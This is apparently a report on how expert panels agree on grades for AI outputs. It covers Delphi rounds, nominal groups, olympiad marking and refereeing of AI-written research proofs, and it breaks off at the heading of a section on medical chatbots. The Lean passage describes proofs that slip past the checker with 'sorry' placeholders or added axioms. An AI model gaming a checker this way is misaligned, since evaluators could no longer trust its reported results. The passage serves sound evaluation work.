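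Only 8.9% of the variation in the applicants' scores came from differences between proposals, while 20% came from some reviewers being more generous than others. Because so little of the variation reflects the proposals, the average of ten reviews has a reliability of only about 0.5. Butters and colleagues resampled the reviews and found that, on average, only 5.5 of the ten chosen proposals would be chosen again, so averaging without discussion was also imprecise. The panel met only once, so its decisions could not be tested in a comparable way, and nobody yet knows which selection will produce better research.

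Correcting for differences in reviewers' leniency would be an inexpensive improvement. If the foundation could do this perfectly, the reliability of the ten-review average would rise from 0.49 to about 0.56. The real gain would be smaller, because four or five reviews per person allow only a rough correction. Graders of AI outputs usually score many more items each, which makes their leniency easier to estimate.

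### Experiments that favor independent grades

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, asked 144 students to estimate quantities such as the population density of Switzerland. Each student guessed each quantity five times. Some saw no one else's guesses, some saw the average of their group's previous guesses, and some saw all of them. When students saw other guesses, their own guesses moved closer together and they grew more confident, but their averages did not become more accurate.

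Farrell (2011) replied in *Social Influence Benefits the Wisdom of Individuals in the Crowd* that the individual guesses had improved. Both findings can hold, because of an identity:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − average squared distance of the individuals from their mean

Suppose the right grade is 3, and three graders give 2, 4 and 6. Their mean is 4, with a squared error of 1. The individual grades have an average squared error of 3.67 and a spread, or average squared distance from the mean, of 2.67. If the graders see one another's grades and move to 3.5, 4 and 4.5, their average squared error falls to 1.17 and the spread to 0.17, but the mean is still 4 and its error is unchanged. An evaluator who needs only the final grade gains nothing from this and loses the wide spread, which was evidence that the grade was doubtful.

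The students in that experiment exchanged numbers without reasons, so it is a better model of announcing scores than of a real discussion.

Kurvers and colleagues (2016), in *Boosting Medical Diagnostics by Pooling Independent Judgments*, used over 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by more than 140 doctors. They simulated groups by combining doctors' separate judgments and compared each group with its best member. The groups beat their best member when the doctors were about equally accurate, but not when their accuracy differed too much.

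Three doctors who make independent mistakes illustrate the reason. If the best is right 90% of the time and the others 80%, their majority vote is right 93% of the time. If the others are right only 70% of the time, the majority is right 87% of the time, which is worse than the best doctor alone, because the two weaker doctors too often outvote a correct diagnosis. Pooling works best among people who have all read the item, so the same problem may well arise on an NIH panel, where a member who has only listened to the summaries has the same vote as a reviewer who has studied the application.

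### Experiments that favor talking

Navajas and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregated Knowledge From a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds*, asked an audience of 5,180 people eight numerical questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. The audience then split into groups of five, which discussed some of the questions and agreed on answers. Averaging the answers of as few as four groups gave a better estimate than averaging the thousands of original individual answers.

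This result conflicts less with Lorenz's than it seems to. People in the groups could exchange arguments ("it's about 100 floors, and a floor is three meters"), which can expose an absurd guess, while the students in Lorenz's experiment could see only numbers. Navajas and colleagues also averaged the answers of groups that had not heard one another, so one group's mistakes could still cancel another's. An evaluator with six experts could copy this design by having two groups of three discuss each item separately and then averaging their grades. The gap between the two grades would also show how reproducible the grades are, which a single group of six could not show.

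Discussion helps most when a right answer is hard to find but easy to recognize. In *Collaborative Reasoning*, Moshman and Geil (1998) gave students a well-known logic puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". They had to choose the cards that could prove the rule false. Only 9% of students working alone got it right, compared with 75% of groups of five or six.

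A majority vote would almost never have found the right answer here, because fewer than 1% of groups of five would contain three people who could solve the puzzle alone. Even a rule that accepted the right answer whenever one member had it would have succeeded only about 40% of the time. Many of the groups must therefore have worked the answer out together.

Laughlin and Ellis (1986), in *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks*, set out what has to be true for a single correct member to persuade a group:

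- The members accept the same rules for what counts as correct, such as arithmetic or a legal code.
- The group has enough information to reach the answer.
- The members who are wrong know enough to recognize the right answer when they see it.
- The member who is right has the ability, time and motivation to demonstrate it.

The invalid contract clause meets all four conditions if the graders are lawyers and can look up the statute. If they are not lawyers, the third condition fails, and the grader who spotted the clause has to rely on persuasion. A grant proposal usually fails the first condition, because reviewers don't share a rule for how much novelty makes up for a risky method. Many grades of AI outputs fall in between, because a rubric supplies rules for only part of the judgment.

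### Which items to discuss, and how

Because one set of outputs usually contains several kinds of items, an evaluator can choose the procedure for each item or criterion separately.

| Item | Likely error | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Has a checkable answer, such as a dose or a legal rule | One grader found something the others overlooked | Discuss, or have someone verify the point |
| Asks for an overall rating, such as the promise of a research plan | Graders err in different directions | Average independent grades |
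| Depends on a vague criterion | Each panel invents its own standard | Rewrite the criterion, then grade again |
| Gets its grade from one strong grader and several weak ones | The weak outvote the strong | Give the strong grader more weight |
| Tempts every grader into the same mistake | The errors are nearly identical | Check against outside evidence, since neither averaging nor talking will help |

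Where discussion is worthwhile, graders should again lock in their own grades first, and a few more rules can preserve most of those grades' independence. Graders should share their reasons before their grades. The least senior grader should speak first, since junior graders have more reason to defer to senior ones than the reverse. The evidence for this last rule is indirect, coming from experiments on status and cascades, but following it has no drawback. Anonymity, which Delphi rounds provide, hides seniority altogether.

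After the discussion, everyone should vote in private, without a publicly announced range. A member who changes a grade should give a reason that somebody else can check, such as a missing control group, just as an adjudicator should when revising a blind grade.

The evaluator can then compare the final grades with the average of the locked ones. If some changes cite something checkable and the rest only move toward the senior member's grade, it makes sense to accept the first kind and keep the locked average for the others. A group that took no part in the discussion can also grade a sample of the outputs. If the discussed grades are no closer to the new group's average than the locked average was, the evaluator can cancel the meetings and use the time to collect more independent grades.

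## The Delphi method and the nominal group technique: anonymous rounds and structured meetings

Members of an NIH panel learn from one another's reasons, but they also learn who gave which score before they vote. Two older procedures let experts share reasons with less social pressure. The experts never meet in the Delphi method. The nominal group technique brings them together, but a leader controls the discussion and everyone grades in private.

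### How Delphi works

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, developed Delphi in the late 1940s and early 1950s. In 1951 they used it to estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output to a given level. Nobody could look up the answer, and *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) lists three drawbacks of asking a committee: one member may dominate, much of the talk serves personal or group interests, and members feel pressure to conform.

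*RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) describes four features of the Delphi method. Panelists answer a questionnaire anonymously, so they can change their answers without losing face. They answer the same questions in at least two rounds. Between rounds they receive controlled feedback, which is a summary of the group's answers and usually some of the reasons for them, but not the rest of the conversation. At the end, the organizer calculates the group's answer, often as a median, so nobody has to agree and every opinion counts.

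### The nominal group technique

Delbecq and Van de Ven, at the University of Wisconsin, developed a version for people who can sit in one room. Seaver (1978), in *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals*, sets out the steps:

1. Members write down their own judgments in silence.
2. Each member presents that judgment to the group, without discussion.
3. The group discusses the judgments, and a leader keeps the talk relevant and stops anyone from dominating it.
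4. Each member reconsiders and makes a second judgment alone.
5. The leader combines the second judgments mathematically.

In a structured meeting, members know who holds which view. This can be useful, since a pediatrician's opinion about an infant's dose should count for more than a dermatologist's, and Seaver criticizes Delphi for hiding who gave each opinion. But members hear one another's preferences before the reasons for them, as in NIH meetings.

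### The RAND/UCLA method and its test for disagreement

RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) combined private rating with a meeting to decide which medical treatments are appropriate for which patients. Between 9 and 18 experts read a review of the evidence and privately rate each treatment from 1 to 9. Each expert then receives a report of all the ratings, with their own marked. The panel meets for a day or two, and a moderator leads a discussion of the treatments whose ratings diverged. The experts then rate the treatments again and do not have to agree.

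A median rating of 7 to 9 means the treatment is "appropriate", 4 to 6 "uncertain" and 1 to 3 "inappropriate". If the panel disagrees, the result is "uncertain" whatever the median. According to *Accelerating diagnosis of degenerative cervical myelopathy through improved education*, a nine-member panel disagrees when at least three members rate the treatment 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9. *Definitions of measurement of agreement for different panel sizes* raises both minimums to four for panels of 11 to 13 and to five for panels of 14 to 16.

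A second test works for a panel of any size. Write P30 and P70 for the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings. The panel disagrees if

P70 − P30 > 2.35 + 1.5 × |5 − (P30 + P70)/2|

The left side is the spread of the middle 40% of the panel's ratings. The right side is the largest spread the method tolerates, which grows as the ratings lean toward one end of the scale. If the middle ratings run from 3 to 7, the spread is 4 and the limit is 2.35, so the panel disagrees. If they run from 5 to 9, the spread is still 4 but the limit is 5.35, so the panel does not disagree. According to *Development of a core outcome set for behavioural weight management programmes*, the method's developers added this correction after finding that a smaller spread was enough to signal disagreement when ratings were symmetric around the middle of the scale.

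### One contested answer, seven graders, two rounds

Suppose seven physicians grade how safe the fever answer is for a parent to follow, from 1 (dangerous) to 9 (completely safe). The parent never mentioned the baby's age. After the first round, physician D, who gave a 7, receives this sheet:

| Grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of graders | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
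| Your grade | | | | | | | X | | |

Reasons, in random order:

- A baby under three months with a fever needs a doctor at once, and the list of warning signs leaves this out.
- The dose comes before the question about weight, and a hurried parent may stop reading there.
- The dose per kilogram is correct, and the answer offers to calculate the amount.
- Parents will see the age limits on the package.

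The sheet omits the median so that graders have no single number to aim for. Grader D, who had not noticed the missing warning, checks the answer and lowers their score to 4. Grader F lowers theirs by a point without giving a reason.

| Grader | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Median | Spread (P70 − P30) | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
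| Round 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 4.0 | 2.35 |

The panel disagrees in both rounds. One physician's change of grade moved the median by three points because the other six are split into two equal camps, and the median is the grade that falls between them. Reporting only the 4 would be misleading, since only one physician gave that grade.

The organizer now has to decide whether to run a third round. *Towards an Understanding of Developer Experience-Driven Transparency in Software Ecosystems* (2025) notes that a Delphi study can stop on consensus, on stability or after a fixed number of rounds. It used consensus, defined as an interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the answers) of at most 1 and a standard deviation of at most 1.5. The fever panel has an interquartile range of 4, so under that rule the panel would continue until one camp gave in. Khodyakov and colleagues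 warn that extra rounds make people drop out or abandon a minority view just to finish.

A better rule for this panel would have three parts:

- If the first round shows no disagreement, stop there.
- Otherwise, stop after the first later round in which at most one of the seven graders moves by two points or more and nobody offers a new reason.
- Stop after three rounds in any case.

The fever panel stops after round 2. Only D moved by two points or more, and the reason that persuaded D was already on everyone's sheet. The organizer records all seven grades, the median and the word "disagreement". The low graders worry about a very young baby and the high graders do not, so adding the baby's age to the question would probably resolve more of the disagreement than another round.

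### Delphi against meetings, nominal groups and averaging

Dalkey had ten graduate students estimate figures from almanacs, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. They formed two groups of five, and each group answered ten questions by discussion and ten by anonymous questionnaire, the Delphi method. Delphi gave the more accurate answer on 13 questions and discussion on 7. If the two methods were equally good, Delphi would be more accurate on at least 13 of the 20 questions about one time in eight.

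Gustafson and colleagues (1973) reached a very different result, which Seaver describes. Their groups estimated the odds that a person of a given height was a man rather than a woman. Nominal groups did best and Delphi groups did worst, with ordinary discussion and simple averaging in between. Gough (1975) also ranked nominal groups first, but by a small margin, and Fischer (1975) found almost no difference among the methods.

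Fischer attributed much of the contrast to how Gustafson and colleagues measured error. If the true ratio is 100 to 1 and a group estimates 50 to 1, the estimate is off by half. But if men and women are equally common, the probability that the person is a man falls only from 99% to 98%.

Seaver ran a larger comparison with ten groups of four, mostly graduate students. For each general-knowledge question, every member chose one of two answers and gave the probability that it was right. The score below rewards giving a high probability to the right answer, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.50.

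| Procedure | Group's score | Reduction in spread among members |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the first answers | 0.562 | – |
| Delphi | 0.573 | 25% |
| Nominal group | 0.599 | 27% |
| Discussion until consensus | 0.556 | 53% |

Individual members scored only 0.494 before any exchange, and averaging their first answers gave the largest improvement. The type of interaction had no statistically significant effect on the groups' scores. Seaver concluded that simple averaging is often adequate. As on the grant panels, discussion until consensus produced the most agreement but not a better score.

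The reviews look more favorable to Delphi. In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, Rowe and Wright (1999) found that Delphi beat statistical averaging in 12 studies, lost in 2 and tied in 2. Against ordinary discussion it won 5, lost 1 and tied 2. If the methods were equally good, a result of 12 to 2 or better would occur less than one time in 100, and 5 to 1 or better about one time in nine. The evidence that Delphi beats averaging is stronger than the evidence that it beats a meeting. But these counts do not show how large the gains were. Delphi also has the advantage of extra working time when it is compared with the panel's own first round, as in many of Dalkey's experiments.

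Woudenberg (1991), quoted in Häder's *Zur Evaluation der Delphi-Technik* (1996), concluded that the accuracy of methods such as Delphi depends largely on factors including the leader's skill and the participants' motivation. Woudenberg also wrote that Delphi's reliability "can hardly be expected to exist". Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974) had already called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

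Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures, and Woudenberg doubted that the choice of method matters much. Delphi and the nominal group technique both have experts judge alone first and revise in private. For an evaluator, those two steps probably matter more than the choice between a questionnaire and a meeting.

### Convergence and the pull of the median

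Answers usually move closer together from one round to the next, and organizers can easily mistake this for greater accuracy. Dalkey checked accuracy on 220 questions whose answers he knew. The group's median became more accurate on 89, less accurate on 51 and did not change on 80. The spread of answers shrank by much more than the error did. People farther from the median were more likely to change their answers, and Dalkey found that this "pull of the median" was much stronger than the pull of the true answer.

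Häder found nearly the same success rate when experts estimated the results of opinion surveys and received only averages and measures of spread between rounds. The error shrank on 37 of 58 estimates and grew on 21.

A group's estimate can improve when members move toward the mean, even if nobody learns anything. In Dalkey's experiments, people who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate than people who changed theirs. Suppose the true value is 10, two well-informed experts say 12, and two others say 20 and 24. The mean is 17. If the well-informed experts keep their answers and the other two move halfway to the mean, to 18.5 and 20.5, the new mean is 15.75, which is closer to the true value. If all four move to the mean, the estimate stays at 17.

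Seaver also found that when a group of four first split three to one, the lone dissenter switched sides 48% of the time, while members of the majority switched 15% of the time. Some dissenters were surely right to switch, since three people who agree are more likely to be right than the one who disagrees. But after the exchange, the groups gave more extreme probabilities, which matched the share of correct answers less well. An evaluator should therefore measure doubt by the spread of the first-round grades, not the final ones.

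In a three-round experiment, Dalkey found that feedback of reasons did not improve accuracy, even though reasons can contain new information and so should be more useful than numbers. In one group, people whose second answers fell outside the middle half of the first-round answers wrote down their reasons, and the organizers passed these on. A control group saw only numbers. In another experiment, where participants also saw reasons, their answers were most accurate in the second round and got worse afterward.

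This evidence applies less to expert grading than it seems to. Students guessing how many telephones Africa has can offer few facts that would correct a colleague, whereas the note about young babies pointed D to a gap that anyone can verify. The chest X-ray panels are a closer comparison, because their members quickly accepted a rib fracture once a colleague pointed it out. An evaluator should probably send graders the reasons but not the median. Dalkey similarly suggested telling people only where they stood in the distribution, so that they would have no target to move toward.

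Asking for a range may also help. Dalkey had 30 people give a low, a middle and a high estimate for each of 20 questions. Between rounds, the median improved on ten questions and got worse on only one, the largest gain in the series. The experiment had no control group, but the change is easy to try. A physician's answer of "between 3 and 7, depending on the baby's age" also gives the organizer more information than an answer of "5".

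### Delphi in evaluations of language models

Evaluators have recently used Delphi mainly to decide what to measure. *Evaluating Quality of Gaming Narratives Co-created with AI* (2025) uses a Delphi study to validate and refine a list of qualities that make a game's story good. The panel works on this rubric, and grading each story remains a separate step.

In *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), experts rated items in rounds to create a reference for studying the preferences of language models. They had reached consensus on 29 of 48 items by the second round. A third round, with concrete examples, added two more, and 87.8% of individual ratings did not change. Ratings can therefore stabilize without the experts agreeing. The second-round consensus included none of the four items on emotions or the three on advanced AI, so a model that departs from the experts' median on those items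 is not necessarily wrong.

*On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026) comes closest to settling individual grades. In each of three rounds, senior software engineers summarized a set of code snippets, judged how easy each was to understand, and ranked them. Between rounds, they saw anonymous summaries of the group's responses. The researchers treat the final ranking as an approximation of ground truth, but it measures how easily people understand code, not whether a model's code is correct.

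*Scalable Delphi* (2026) replaces the experts with language models. Each model plays a different expert, gives an estimate with a written rationale, and revises it after feedback. Another model acts as mediator. This removes most of the cost, but if one model plays every expert, the simulated experts probably share many of its errors.

*The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) classifies consensus as strong, conditional, operational or divergent. A label such as "conditional" would suit the fever answer better than any single number, because the answer's safety depends on the baby's age.

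All these projects used Delphi for rubrics, references or estimates. None used it to settle the final grades for a model's individual answers, and cost is a likely reason.

### Rounds, days and hours

In Dalkey's comparison, groups spent about two and a half hours on five questions, or half an hour per person per question, including four rounds of questionnaires. Two rounds on a short AI answer should take less. The table gives rough times for 20 disputed answers, assuming each of seven experts needs 10 minutes to read and grade an answer and 5 minutes to reconsider it.

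| Procedure | Expert hours | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| One third reader | 3 | a day |
| Seven independent grades, averaged | 23 | a week |
| Nominal group of seven, with 10 minutes of discussion and re-grading per answer | 47 | a day, once everyone is free |
| Delphi with seven experts and two rounds | 35 | about three weeks |

The three weeks include one week for each round and a few days after each to prepare summaries and results. RAND's online system, with three or four rounds, usually takes four weeks. The organizer also needs perhaps 5 minutes per answer to summarize the reasons, and a careless summary could bias the second round. For an overall rating, it would be better to use the same 35 expert hours to collect ten independent grades per answer instead of seven revised ones.

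At this rate, running Delphi on the roughly 6,600 HealthBench cases on which physicians disagreed would take more than 11,500 expert hours, compared with about 1,100 for a third reader. Using Delphi on cases where graders already agree would make even less sense. Dalkey found that when a group's first answer was very accurate, further changes tended to make it worse, and he suggested skipping the later rounds if the organizer could identify such questions in advance.

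Delphi is easier to justify when many later grades depend on one decision. If seven physicians spend two rounds deciding whether an offer at the end of an answer counts as asking for the baby's weight, graders can apply that ruling to every similar answer. Delphi also suits a single answer that could cause serious harm, or a panel that would defer to its most senior member in a meeting. The organizer can choose a few items for Delphi from the disagreements that a third reader found hardest to decide.

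## Mathematical proofs written by AI: marking, negotiation and unanimity

In the Delphi method, experts are anonymous so that their status doesn't outweigh their reasons. Mathematicians who mark proofs need this protection less, because anyone who finds a gap can point to the line where it occurs and colleagues can check it. They still disagree, often about how much detail a proof needs, and they settle these disputes by methods ranging from formal negotiation to a rule of unanimity.

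### How the Olympiad agrees on a score

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students write proofs for six problems. The IMO's *Regulations* describe how each solution gets a whole-number score out of seven.

1. Before the contest, the Jury, which consists of every country's team leader and a chair, approves a marking scheme for each problem.
2. The student's own team leader and deputy assess the solution. Coordinators, whom the host country provides, assess it independently.
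3. Two coordinators meet the leader and deputy and try to agree on a score.
4. If they fail, the dispute goes to the captain for that problem and then to the chief coordinator.
5. If the leader and the chief coordinator still disagree, the chief coordinator recommends a score and the Jury decides by majority vote.

The leader is partly an advocate, since the regulations make leaders responsible for seeing that their students get fair scores. This helps when a coordinator has overlooked a line in an untidy solution. But a leader has little reason to dispute a score that is too high, so negotiation mostly corrects marks that are too low, and the coordinators have to find any hidden gaps themselves. Because the host country's students would otherwise be marked by their compatriots, the leader and deputy of the country that submitted the problem act as their coordinators.

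### Two gold-medal scores in 2025

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved five of that year's six problems and earned 35 of 42 points. According to Scientific American, this was the lowest score that earned a gold medal.

Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the Olympiad's coordinators marked Google DeepMind's solutions by the same criteria as the students'. OpenAI wrote, in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that three former IMO medalists had marked each of its model's proofs independently, "with scores finalized after unanimous consensus". A press report, *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, adds that OpenAI organized the panel and that the medalists marked blind.

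Official marking prevents a company from choosing lenient graders and holds the model to the same standard as the students. But it covers only the written solutions. The IMO confirmed that Google DeepMind's answers were complete and correct, and said that its review did not validate the system or process that produced them.

OpenAI's unanimity rule guards against one or two careless graders, since a proof fails if any of the three finds a gap. It does not help if the company picks three graders who are all too generous. OpenAI partly made up for this by posting the proofs online, where anyone could look for errors. It is unclear from OpenAI's statement whether the medalists' first scores matched or whether they talked until they agreed. Publishing the first scores would have shown this.

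TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* reports an objection from Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's effort, that nobody could verify OpenAI's medal because OpenAI had not used the official marking guidelines. Luong had a stake in the comparison, but his point is a good one, because with a score of 35, losing a single point would have meant losing the gold. Outside readers can find a false step, but they need the marking scheme to know whether skipping an easy case loses a point. If each of the five perfect scores had an independent one-in-ten chance of losing a point under the official scheme, OpenAI would have had a 59% chance of keeping the gold.

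The 2026 Olympiad, held in Shanghai in July, used the same marking procedure. Its rules cover only student contestants and do not provide for anyone to act as team leader for an AI system, so a company that wants an official score needs a separate arrangement with the organizers.

### First Proof: who found the gaps

Proofs of research problems are much harder to grade than olympiad proofs because research problems, unlike olympiad problems, usually have no known solution or marking scheme. In the First Proof project, mathematicians set problems whose solutions they have found but not yet published. The project released its first ten problems in February 2026 and the solutions about a week later. *First Proof* (2026), the paper that introduced the project, specified no formal grading scheme, so AI companies assessed their own proofs and other mathematicians argued about them online, and several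 early verdicts later changed.

| Proof | First verdict | Later verdict | What changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, problem 2 | Likely correct, according to OpenAI | Incorrect | The organizers' commentary and analysis by outside mathematicians |
| Google DeepMind, problem 7, first version | Passed an automatic check by another Google model after revision | Critically flawed | Expert readers |
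| Google DeepMind, problem 8, second version | Correct, according to three specialists out of three | Correct according to five experts, incomplete according to two | Doubts from one of the company's own mathematicians |

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges the mistake on problem 2 and lists five other proofs that are probably correct. The Google DeepMind verdicts come from *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026). The team ran two versions of Aletheia, the company's mathematics agent.

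The flawed proof of problem 7 concerned the Euler characteristic, a number that summarizes the form of a shape. The proof assumed that this number must be even if a symmetry swaps all of a shape's points in pairs. That holds for shapes that meet certain finiteness conditions, but the proof never showed that this shape met them. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) calls the error "highly concealed" and reports that a checker based on GPT-5.4 could easily flag the wrong fault, an unstated assumption that mathematicians accept by convention for this problem. Objections to a proof therefore also need checking by someone who knows the field's conventions.

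After the internal mathematician raised doubts about Problem 8, Feng and colleagues gathered seven opinions in all, four from specialists in the field and three from mathematicians in neighboring ones. All seven agreed on the mathematics, and none claimed to have found an error. They disagreed about whether two sketchy steps were detailed enough for the proof to count as "publishable after minor revisions", the standard Google DeepMind had adopted.

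When graders disagree about the standard, the verdict depends heavily on the voting rule and the size of the panel. A random panel of three of those seven experts would accept the proof by majority 86% of the time, but unanimously only 29% of the time. Google DeepMind counted the problem as solved because a majority of the experts accepted the proof, and it disclosed the split. Under a unanimity rule, its count of solved problems would have been five instead of six.

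### How often experts split

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *RMA*, had mathematicians mark six AI systems' solutions to the first batch without knowing which system wrote each one. At least three experts judged each solution. A solution counted as correct or incorrect only if they were unanimous, and otherwise as inconclusive.

| System | Correct | Inconclusive | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
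| RMA | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Aletheia (6 solutions) | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2R | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| GPT Deep Research | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The experts split on 7 of the 56 solutions (12.5%). That rate looks low partly because the weakest systems produced many plainly wrong proofs. Of the 23 solutions that at least one expert accepted, they split on 30%. The choice of rule matters most for GPT-5.2R, which solved three problems under unanimity but could have solved as many as seven under majority voting.

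First Proof introduced formal grading in its second batch, which Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *First Proof Second Batch*. Four AI systems submitted 39 solutions to ten new problems. The organizers replaced the systems' names with random animal names and recruited three specialists for each problem, 30 in all. Two or three of them refereed each solution at a two-day meeting at Harvard. They could ask one another to clarify mathematical points, but each had to judge the solution separately. The editors then read the reports and chose one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two counted as a pass.

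The editors also gave referees a practical test for distinguishing minor from major revisions. A revision was minor if the referee was so confident another expert could fix the error that nobody would need to review the fix. With this test, referees can judge whether a proof has enough detail by considering what a competent reader could supply, which would probably have helped with problem 8 in the first batch.

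The editors' summaries describe no solution that one referee would have passed and another failed. The longest debate was over whether one solution deserved major revisions or rejection, both failing grades. The solution relied on a "fact" that does not appear in the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

However, Zhao and colleagues had their own experts grade second-batch submissions and did not fully reproduce the results. The costs they list for the four systems match First Proof's to the dollar, so the two panels appear to have graded the same solutions.

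| System | Problems passed by First Proof's referees and editors | Problems passed by Zhao's panel |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 | 7 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 5 | 3 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 3 |
| Princeton Momus | 1 | 1 |

The panels must have differed on at least four of the solutions from UCLA and ChatGPT, and on more if some differences canceled out. One likely reason is that they treated borrowed ideas differently. Several solutions that First Proof passed had copied published arguments without credit, and its editors had told referees not to fail a correct and comprehensible proof for bad citations. Another reason may be a difference in expertise, since Zhao's ten mathematicians covered ten problems from unrelated fields, with at least three on each, so they judged three or more problems each on average. Zhao's team also built RMA, one of the systems its panel graded, which is a reason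 to give more weight to First Proof's verdicts.

Referee reports can also serve as a reference standard for AI checkers. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the second-batch reports to build a test of 16 proofs with 24 known errors. As with the retina photographs, a checker could lose marks for finding an error that all the experts missed.

### Why one dissenter can outweigh a majority

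A proof fails if a single necessary step fails, so a referee who has found a bad step can be right even if every other referee missed it. Proofs also meet the conditions for a demonstrable answer described in the experiments on group problem-solving, because mathematicians share the rules of logic and can usually recognize a gap once someone points it out.

In the second batch, one solution to a probability problem rested on a lemma, and the referees constructed a counterexample to it. Another cited "Proposition 9.1" of an earlier paper for a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove, but anyone who opened that paper could see that it contained no such statement. A third cited a result as true everywhere when it was true only *almost* everywhere (exceptions can exist but are negligibly rare). Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have trouble isolating this error,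 but all three referees recommended rejection.

A unanimity rule gives a lone dissenter a veto. Suppose that three referees read a proof separately, and that each has a 60% chance of noticing the gap if the proof is flawed and a 10% chance of raising a mistaken objection if it is sound.

| Rule | Flawed proof passes | Sound proof fails |
|---|---|---|
| One referee decides | 40% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 35% | 3% |
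| All three must accept, no discussion | 6% | 27% |
| All three must accept after checking every objection together | 6% | near 0% |

Majority voting catches barely more flaws than a single referee. Requiring unanimity catches most flaws, but one mistaken objection is then enough to reject a sound proof. Discussion prevents this if the objector has to identify the line they object to and the others can tell whether the objection holds. The last row shows the ideal case, since in practice a referee may give in to a confident colleague.

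Under a unanimity rule, a single referee's veto works less well when the objection is that a step needs more detail. Nobody can refute that objection, and a larger panel is more likely to include someone who makes it. Evaluators who compare AI systems under this rule should therefore give every solution the same number of referees.

Refereeing like this took about a day and a half of expert time per solution, as thirty people spent two days on 39 solutions. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, by contrast, had produced all ten of its solutions for $117. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, told Scientific American that grading an AI's solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task".

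The third batch, whose results came out in October 2026, put some of this burden on the systems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that an incorrect proof could score below zero, while a blank or an admitted partial result scored zero for correctness. Scores ran from −1 to 1, and 0.5 or more counted as correct. If a wrong proof loses as many points as a right one gains, a system should submit only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. One system, Siege, declined five of the ten problems and got three of the others right, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). ProofCouncil got the most right, with nine. That is three more than First Proof's editors passed in the second batch, but *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two batches, because both the problems and the scoring had changed.

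### What a proof checker settles

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a theorem and its proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules and rejects the proof if any step does not. This rejection works like a dissenting grader's veto, without the risk that the grader skims a page or gives in to a senior colleague. Lean also removes the dispute over how much detail is enough, because it requires every step.

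Evaluators still have to close some loopholes. A proof can contain "sorry", a placeholder that tells Lean to accept a step without proof, or it can add the desired result as an axiom. Zhao and colleagues rejected such proofs when they tested AI systems on 300 theorems in Lean. One of the systems, RMA, proved 213.

Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement is the one they meant. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts how, in January 2026, this question delayed the verdict on one of the many problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI systems produced a proof, but the problem's wording on the website that collects these problems was vague, and the proof settled only one reading of it. Participants in the site's forum discussed what Erdős had probably intended, not whether the argument was valid, and decided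 that the proof was a partial result. A user named Barreto then asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend the argument to the version the forum had identified as the real problem. The AI system Aristotle wrote the proof in Lean, and the forum came to regard the problem as fully solved.

Small details of a formal statement can change its meaning. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, because they include no negative numbers. A statement that uses subtraction carelessly may therefore be much easier to prove than the original problem. If a statement's assumptions contradict one another, Lean will accept a correct derivation of any conclusion.

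Ordinary proofs can fail to answer the question asked in the same way. One second-batch solution proved a weaker theorem than the one First Proof posed. On problem 5 of the first batch, one version of Aletheia used an outdated meaning of a technical term, and the reviewers classified its answer as a misinterpretation without checking the mathematics.

An evaluator could have two mathematicians separately write out in plain words what the formal statement asserts, then compare both versions with the original problem. They could also test the statement on small cases whose answers they know. When OpenAI released ten machine-checked proofs in August 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that a mathematician still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the open problem. Checking this match usually takes much less reading than refereeing a proof, but the reader also has to check every definition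 the statement relies on, because a mistake in a definition can change the question as much as a mistake in the statement itself.

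## Medical chatbot answers: errors on which the graders agree

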